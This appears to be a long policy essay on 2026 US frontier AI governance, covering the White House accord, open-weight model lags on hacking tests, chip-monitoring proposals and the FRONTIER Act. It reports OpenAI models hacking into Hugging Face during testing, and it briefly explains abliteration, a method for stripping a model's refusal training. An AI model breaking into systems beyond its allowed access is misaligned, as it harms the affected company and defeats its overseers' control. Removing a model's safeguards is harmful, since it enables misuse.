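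Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too, but he fears what a president could do in secret. Officials could, for instance, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested sold its own, or demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release.

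Conner offers no evidence that any of these hypothetical abuses has occurred. Publication matters even to someone who trusts the tests, because nobody could detect the first two abuses without knowing who had received a model and why. Accelerationists would conclude that no president should have this power at all, while Conner wants Congress to define it, with disclosure and judicial review.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

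The framework covers models that are nearly ready for release, but the summer's AI-driven cyberattacks happened during testing. The next agreement covered earlier stages of development and did not require government permission.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page in which the companies promised to supervise themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June. The accord has four layers:

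1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to enter computer systems it should not touch.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and fixes them when they fail.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members reads the audit reports and makes the company correct its faults.

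Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism. In substance, the accord is close to the audit model that some safety advocates prefer to licensing. It has a wider scope than the June framework because it includes biological and chemical weapons and starts with training. But an audit changes behaviour only if somebody outside the company learns of a bad result and can act on it, and under the accord bad results go to the company's own board.

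Trump also ordered officials that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies among those the force will consult. Putting the intelligence director in charge will not reassure people such as Anton Leicht, who fear that frontier AI will end up with the intelligence agencies.

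The Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It also told laboratories to report incidents in which their models go wrong and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The 2023 licensing proposals included a similar reporting duty, which came before any licence and had a legal basis.

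Baker Botts reports that the Force will consider how existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. This task should appeal to accelerationists, and Verdon and Jeremy Howard both prefer liability to permits. The Force's vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Like Andreessen, he has warned against companies using safety fears to win rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. He has also opened an FTC investigation into several leading AI companies for possible deception and risks to consumers. Because Ferguson can use legal powers against companies whose voluntary cooperation the Force is seeking, they may find its requests as hard to refuse as OpenAI found the one in June.

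The signatories agreed to deadlines for the accord when they met members of the Force on 3 December. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to set up its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, so a committee that meets early may have no finished standards to judge the company against.

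## Open-weight models and chip controls

Every model that the US government restricted between April and July 2026 ran on servers its developer controlled, so the developer could choose its customers and shut the model off. Developers of open-weight models cannot do either once they release the weights, and the White House's testing framework reportedly excludes these models. If an attacker can download a comparable model from a Chinese company, requiring permits for American companies limits the attacker much less than it appears to. A government that wanted more control could restrict the publication of weights or control the chips used to train models.

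### The open letter of July 2026

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier on general tests. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that the administration did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models.

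Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter on 24 July opposing restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). The text appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories included Andreessen's firm, Y Combinator, Meta, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature was unexpected, because two days before the letter Axios had described the company as joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models.

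The letter's economic argument is that start-ups and universities can build on an open model without training their own or paying a frontier developer for every task. It adds that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agreed with most of this.

The safety argument is more contested. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine, and that a few closed models create single points of failure. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and not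 treat all distillation as theft. The signatories do not specify when a restriction would stop being premature, so both a company that would accept a ban on publishing bioweapon-capable models and one that rejects every ban could sign the letter.

Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large collection of open models. The incident supports the argument about defenders because, as Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, a Chinese open model helped with the defence. The attacking models were closed, which fits the letter's warning about relying on closed models. The programmer who blogs as antirez concluded that the danger comes from a few chief executives making choices for humanity, not from open models. But one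 incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face also has many employees who know how to use such a model.

Amodei disputed the claim about defenders. He fears that a capable model could help attackers quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He denied ever asking for a ban on open models. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would shield his company from competition, but that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and acknowledged that this would work only if China took part.

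Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) dismissed the letter as a list of platitudes that the signatories gave up nothing to endorse. He was mainly responding to critics who feared that the FRONTIER Act, a bill then new in Congress, could kill open source. He argued that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks.

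He is right if some open model could cause a catastrophe that only withholding the model would prevent. A law that exempted open models could still reduce the danger by paying for software repairs or, as Jeremy Howard proposed in 2023, by securing DNA printers, but it could not be relied on to stop misuse that those defences miss. The disagreement with the signatories is therefore mostly about how dangerous open models will become. Anton Leicht, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, thought that hardly anyone was trying to ban open models, but that states will not tolerate the open release of models above some level of risk.

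Mowshowitz also uses liberty, usually an argument for open release, as an argument for withholding dangerous models. He expects that if anyone could download a model capable of mass harm, governments would start monitoring what people do with their computers, leaving everyone less free than if the model had been withheld. Guillaume Verdon, who wants capable AI in private hands as a check on the state, would expect that surveillance even if the model were withheld.

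Most safety organisations are neutral on restricting open-weight models, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights* in Astral Codex Ten. Its author, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, is neutral too. He expects criminals to use open models for expensive but survivable hacks, after which governments will restrict the models without activists' help. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up goodwill and fail. He is less sure about bioterrorism, because attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that the first AI-assisted attack might be very large.

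### Why a licence cannot recall published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, Commerce's order could not have reached the copies already on private machines. Publication also defeats most of the conditions a licence might impose. A developer that runs its own model can monitor requests, filter answers and ban customers. It permanently loses these options once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but other people can remove it. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and deletes it.

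Published model weights cannot be recalled, so a licensing authority must decide on an open model before its release and cannot correct a mistake afterward. This is a reason to test an open model more strictly than a closed one of the same ability. Supporters of open models can fairly object that if irreversibility is enough to reject a model, the authority will never approve an open model at the frontier.

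A licence also binds only developers the government can regulate. If comparable weights appear abroad *L* months after an American company finishes its model, even permanently refusing a licence delays attackers by at most *L* months, and a 30-day review delays them by at most one month.

But *L* may depend on the gate. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why the model did well on general tests but much worse at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block the answers that would have taught it. If so, keeping a dangerous ability from the public also slows the people who would copy it. The accusation is unproven, though, and Chinese developers can train for hacking directly.

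### How far behind the open models are

At the end of June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that, according to two security evaluations, Chinese systems had "already caught up" with the best American models on cybersecurity. The evaluators, software companies Semgrep and Graphistry, had both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

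Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested how well AI systems find one kind of flaw, in which a website shows users other people's records if they change an identifier in the request. Each system received an F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the real flaws and raises few false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32%. Semgrep's own product, which wraps a model in specialised software, scored between 53% and 61%.

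eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 security challenges Graphistry set, tying some closed models. A Claude Opus model working inside Graphistry's own software solved 35.

These results are too narrow to support the claim Axios drew from them. Semgrep tested whether a model could find a single type of flaw, not whether it could break into a network. Its headline comparison was with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, rather than with Mythos. In both evaluations the surrounding software made a large difference, so they partly measured how well each company had set up the model.

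AISI ran broader tests in July on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The first set had 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or exploiting a website, ranging in difficulty from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

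The second set simulated whole attacks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company's network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even at release. AISI used both sets to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

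AISI listed several limits to its findings. It used only a few simulated networks, and none had defenders responding to the attack, so it trusts the seven-month figure less than the four-month one. It did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results also cover only hacking. Most importantly, the lag compares open models with closed ones from February 2026 or before. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI does not claim that open developers will match those jumps as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

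*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing body CAISI, also put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less hacking help from them than these scores suggest.

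AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Browser flaws exploited to take full control (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading models. It still completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. An attacker does not need a reliable model if attempts are cheap. AISI calculated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

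The June and July findings are compatible if Chinese models had caught up in finding some flaws but not in exploiting them. The August evidence fits the same pattern. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. Scores this close may mean the benchmark no longer separates the best models. If an independent test confirmed the result, the lag on that one task would be about two months measured from Mythos 5, or four from Mythos Preview.

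None of these figures measures China's most capable systems. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter against the Fable order, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers may have much better unpublished models. In the same article, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. An unpublished model would matter for the race between the two governments, but it would not help a criminal who depends on downloaded models.

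### What a lag is worth

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, like the head start that Anthropic gave Glasswing's members. That time helps little unless maintainers fix their software, and by late May they had patched few of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers repair 100 a month. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, 600 flaws remain, compared with 300 if it takes seven. If maintainers repair only 20 a month, 920 remain after four months and 860 after seven. At that slower pace, the extra three months hardly help, and money for maintainers would protect more systems than a longer review of the next model.

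Restricting a model can also waste the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, so defenders who relied on it lost about 15% of a four-month head start. Giving approved defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Glasswing and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, uses the time better, but it excludes everyone else, including many small organisations that will face the same attacks later.

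The problem is worse for biological weapons. If Amodei is right that the defence would take years, a lag of four to seven months would end long before it was ready. Protection would then require preventing the publication of such a model everywhere, including in China, which a US release licence cannot do.

### Plan A and the monitoring of chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide in large numbers. Amodei would use this to keep China behind, by refusing to sell it powerful chips and by stopping smuggling. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a more ambitious approach called Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development together. Each would know where all the chips were, so that neither had to trust the other.

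Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defends the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. By his account, the plan would work as follows:

- Factories that make AI chips would register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Companies that buy the chips, such as Google, would do the same and would need permission to resell them.
- Data centres that house the chips would register, pass inspections and meet strict standards against cyberattack.
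- Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they run the code they claim to run.
- The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

The chip controls would not affect people who own phones and laptops. A typical AI chip, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Plan A answers Howard's objection about pooled gaming computers by estimating that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander thinks even the Chinese government could not do this secretly. Ordinary devices are poorly suited to training because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1%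 of frontier scale, and it used AI chips in different places rather than ordinary devices.

He compares the scheme to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection, yet a month's supply costs about $14. He expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent, much less than the yearly fall in the cost of computing. He guesses that the chip industry's regulatory burden would rise from average among American industries to about the 95th percentile.

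The analogy is helpful on cost but awkward on privacy, because pharmacies must also record each customer's prescription in a state database. Plan A has no equivalent for people who use AI, and would even bar consumer AI services from keeping data about their users. These services keep such data now. For example, after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its employees had debated whether to report the killer's earlier chats to the police.

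Alexander also argues that the critics have overlooked existing controls. In January 2026 the Trump administration required AI chipmakers to identify certain customers, certify the customers' physical security and submit chips to outside laboratories for testing. But those rules were part of a policy for selling some chips to China, so they are a weaker precedent for inspecting every large data centre in the United States.

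### Objections to the plan

Alexander's answer to the surveillance-state objection is mostly convincing, because inspecting a few factories and data centres is very different from reading citizens' messages. Other objections are harder to answer.

If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, a government with a halt switch for the chips would have power over all of them. Under Plan A, two governments would hold that power, one of them a dictatorship. Either could use it in an unrelated dispute, though the risk of retaliation might deter them. Vitalik Buterin's all-or-nothing switch would prevent anyone from targeting a single country, but Verdon's warning about central points of control applies to both designs.

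Another objection is that monitoring will spread to hardware that is at first exempt. Plan A says that if production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap and tax it or have the chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Alexander points out that nobody would need a licence for a laptop even then. But the estimate of 5 to 10% applies to a frontier model, and as methods improve, reaching any given level of ability takes less computing power. If training a particular dangerous model took 8% of the world's phones and computers today, and the computing power needed halved every year, it would take 1% in three years. A government worried about that model would then have a reason to monitor much smaller clusters of machines.

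The plan would also stop big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander calls "a genuine cost to freedom". Instead, developers would have to publish the research behind their models so that any company with enough chips could build a similar one. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. That would prevent a monopoly among companies, but it would not give individuals their own models, as Verdon wants. Alexander also concedes that a government could adopt the ban without requiring developers to publish their research, which would lead to the concentration of power the plan was meant to avoid.

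Chip monitoring would come too late for models whose weights are published before it starts. Alexander expects open models to match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if the trend holds, but in the plan's own scenario, politicians do not take it seriously until 2028 or 2029. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so controls on training would not stop anyone from using those weights. The existing controls are also hard to enforce. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that American export rules cover. If that is true, it shows why the plan requires inspections and how much cooperation it would need from Beijing.

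### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to leaving frontier AI to a few companies but does not support openness regardless of the risks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he thinks centralising access in response creates another danger, because a handful of companies then decide who may do research at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

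He proposes a research commons where scientists from many universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes, and that AI needs the same scrutiny from researchers who do not work for its developers. He cites the internet as a precedent because its designers kept the basic protocols open and whole industries grew on them.

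Money is the obvious difficulty for a commons. Konwinski writes that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and he admits that a commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to methods the companies overlook. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open-source software runs mainly on donated labour, whereas AI training also needs expensive hardware and energy. He adds that if the accusations of distillation are true, today's open models depend partly on the closed developers' spending. A commons that did its own training could not rely on that spending.

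The proposal suits both camps better than a licence does, at least in part. Accelerationists would get competition for the largest companies, and safety advocates would get independent experts who can study dangerous models. The open letter's signatories also asked for more computing power for researchers. But the proposal leaves open whether a commons should publish the weights of its models. The commons could let researchers examine a model's internal workings without posting the weights online, a compromise that Mowshowitz credits to Neil Chowdhury. Even then, every additional person with access would make a leak more likely. Konwinski also does not say who would decide which researchers to admit. If the government provided most of the funding, it might expect a say in that decision.

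## The FRONTIER Act and other plans for oversight by statute

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

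Under the bill, developers judged their own models and needed no official's approval to release them. The state's attorney general could sue if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Opponents included Andreessen's firm, Meta and OpenAI, and some of them still treated the bill as a licensing law. Early versions had given them grounds, since they would have created a state agency for frontier models and made developers certify safety under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed both provisions, but a cautious company might still want official reassurance about the meaning of "unreasonable" before releasing a $100 million model. Open-weight developers had a stronger objection, because the bill held them responsible for some modified versions of their models. They can't control what others do with published weights, so the duty might have amounted to a ban on publishing them.

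Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which made Alex Bores a target of Leading the Future.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

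In early June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft federal law called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It ran to 269 pages, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The main dispute was over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Roll Call also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

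Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the draft's central idea, that government-licensed private organisations would check the largest developers, but left out the whistleblower protections listed in the contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It sorts their developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

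| Tier | Test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
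| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would need no framework or audit. People worried about companies keeping their best models to themselves would want such a laboratory in the highest tier.

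A risk framework explains how the developer looks for catastrophic risks, protects its weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the bill offers little to people who fear what the state might do with AI.

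### Who needs a licence

Under the bill, anyone who wants to act as a verifier must obtain a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but developers do not need one. This supports the account given by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, which describes licences for competing verifiers that the government can revoke. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, has described the bill as a licensing scheme for the largest developers.

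The bill requires large developers to register, and the wording of that requirement may explain the confusion. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement contains only facts such as the company's owners, offices and contact persons, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size.

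The verifier does not issue permits either. It inspects the developer's records, systems and staff, and reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary. If it recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that fails to answer but sets no specific penalty for one that answers and declines the changes. A developer may release a new model between reports without waiting for the verifier's approval.

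The verifier accepts a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. No test available today can distinguish a 1% chance from a 6% chance. Accelerationists should like that the standard counts benefits, which many safety rules do not, but people who think some losses are too large to judge by expected value will find it too permissive.

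### A dangerous model and a small laboratory

Northgate, an imaginary developer, has $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years. Near the end of training a new model, its staff discover that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

Northgate must first apply its own published framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model like this, doing so would break the law. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme, could ask a court to stop the release and seek a fine of up to $1 million for each day of violation. That is about 5% of Northgate's average daily revenue if it earned the $20 billion over three years, so the court order would matter more than the fine.

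If Northgate's verifier concludes that its last favourable report is no longer valid because of the model, it has seven days to tell Northgate and the Under Secretary. If it thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order Northgate to stop releasing, training or using the model. The verifier cannot stop the release itself, though Northgate's managers, a court and the Secretary each can.

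A small laboratory that wants to publish a model's weights has no duties under the bill if it used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and nobody can use the bill to stop it, however dangerous the model is. If it used more but has spent less than $1 billion, it belongs to the lowest tier and must publish a report on the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also disclose any risk assessments made under its framework, but the bill does not require it to have a framework, so there may be no assessments to disclose.

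The Secretary can still block that small laboratory with an emergency order if he acts before it publishes the weights. After publication, an order binds the laboratory and anyone who knowingly acts together with it, which might include a website that hosts the weights, but not a stranger who has already downloaded them. The duties would be mostly unenforceable against a Chinese developer.

The bill could also cover some start-ups that don't expect it. The operations counted towards the threshold include those from the original training run and from later changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A court might therefore find that a start-up becomes a frontier developer by slightly adapting a very large open model. The extra duties would be light, but the start-up could also be subject to emergency orders.

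### The emergency power

An emergency order begins as a provisional order. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order must state its basis, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would remove the danger. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government bears the burden of proof. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly on fresh findings.

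Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June gave no explanation and set no conditions for getting the models back, so the bill would have improved the procedure considerably. But it might not have brought the dispute before a judge, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, well within the 45 days.

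The emergency power would also become the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. Critics of the June order had most reason to want this clause, but whether it applies depends on the government's stated grounds. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and Commerce could argue that such a restriction falls outside the bill. The clause would also do little about a request like the one to delay GPT-5.6. A court can declare a request unenforceable, but a developer may still comply without enforcement, as OpenAI did.

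The bill's loose definition of an imminent catastrophic risk weakens the limit further. It defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be imminent but the disaster does not. Almost any model that could help with a weapon presents some risk now. A Secretary who wanted to control ordinary releases could use this wording to turn an emergency power into something close to a licence, renewed every 90 days.

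Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill doesn't count incidents during structured testing as reportable, and that attack began in such testing. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, with no exception for structured testing. The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce's orders the exclusive remedy for imminent risks.

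### Thresholds and weak duties

Accelerationists often object that a regulator will widen its reach once it exists. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but cannot lower them. But other boundaries can still move, because the Under Secretary writes the minimum requirements for risk frameworks, reviews them every year, and decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new report. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless the Under Secretary raises it.

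The same rule creates a problem for safety advocates. As training methods improve, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower it, a step Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in 2023. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take better methods into account but provides no power to act on them.

Safety groups have been cautiously favourable, as in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The Act's weakest duty is probably the requirement that very large developers retain a verifier, which is supposed to be its strongest. Developers must do so within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if an unsympathetic administration never licensed a suitable one.

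Some market-minded analysts support the bill. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far, largely because it does not write technical standards into law. Verifiers can change their methods as models change. This flexibility also leaves much to the Under Secretary's discretion, since the bill requires official approval of every verifier's methods.

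### Regulating companies, and slowing research

Dean Ball shares the bill's preference for private verification. In 2025 he proposed a voluntary version in which developers that submitted to a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers and give the legal protection to the verifiers. It would avoid the standstill that Ball predicted in *What Should Be Done*, because developers could continue releasing models while the Under Secretary took up to 180 days to issue minimum requirements.

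The tiers also resemble Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of individual models. They thought a threshold based on training computation would become outdated, partly because it doesn't count the ability newer systems gain by computing for longer when they answer a question. A company's total spending on AI is harder to disguise and is a better sign of whether it works at the frontier.

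Under the FRONTIER Act, a company has duties only if one of its models crosses the computing threshold, and the company's size then determines how heavy those duties are. A law based only on company size would miss a small laboratory that publishes a dangerous model. Accelerationists may prefer such a law anyway, because it leaves start-ups alone. Safety advocates who worry most about biological weapons have more reason to insist on a rule for models as well.

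Neither approach directly addresses the speed of AI development. On 28 July 2026, five days after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for tools to slow automated AI development. They worry that recursive self-improvement may become too fast for people to check each step.

The FRONTIER Act's reports on internal use would give officials some information about this process. The Secretary could also suspend one developer's internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not include rapid progress itself, and stopping one company would let its rivals catch up. To slow the whole industry, the government would need a rule that applied to several developers at once, and probably an agreement with China. Verdon would regard that as a plain case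 of central control. Someone who supports the FRONTIER Act because it leaves release decisions to developers could reasonably reject the letter's request.

### State laws and the new Congress

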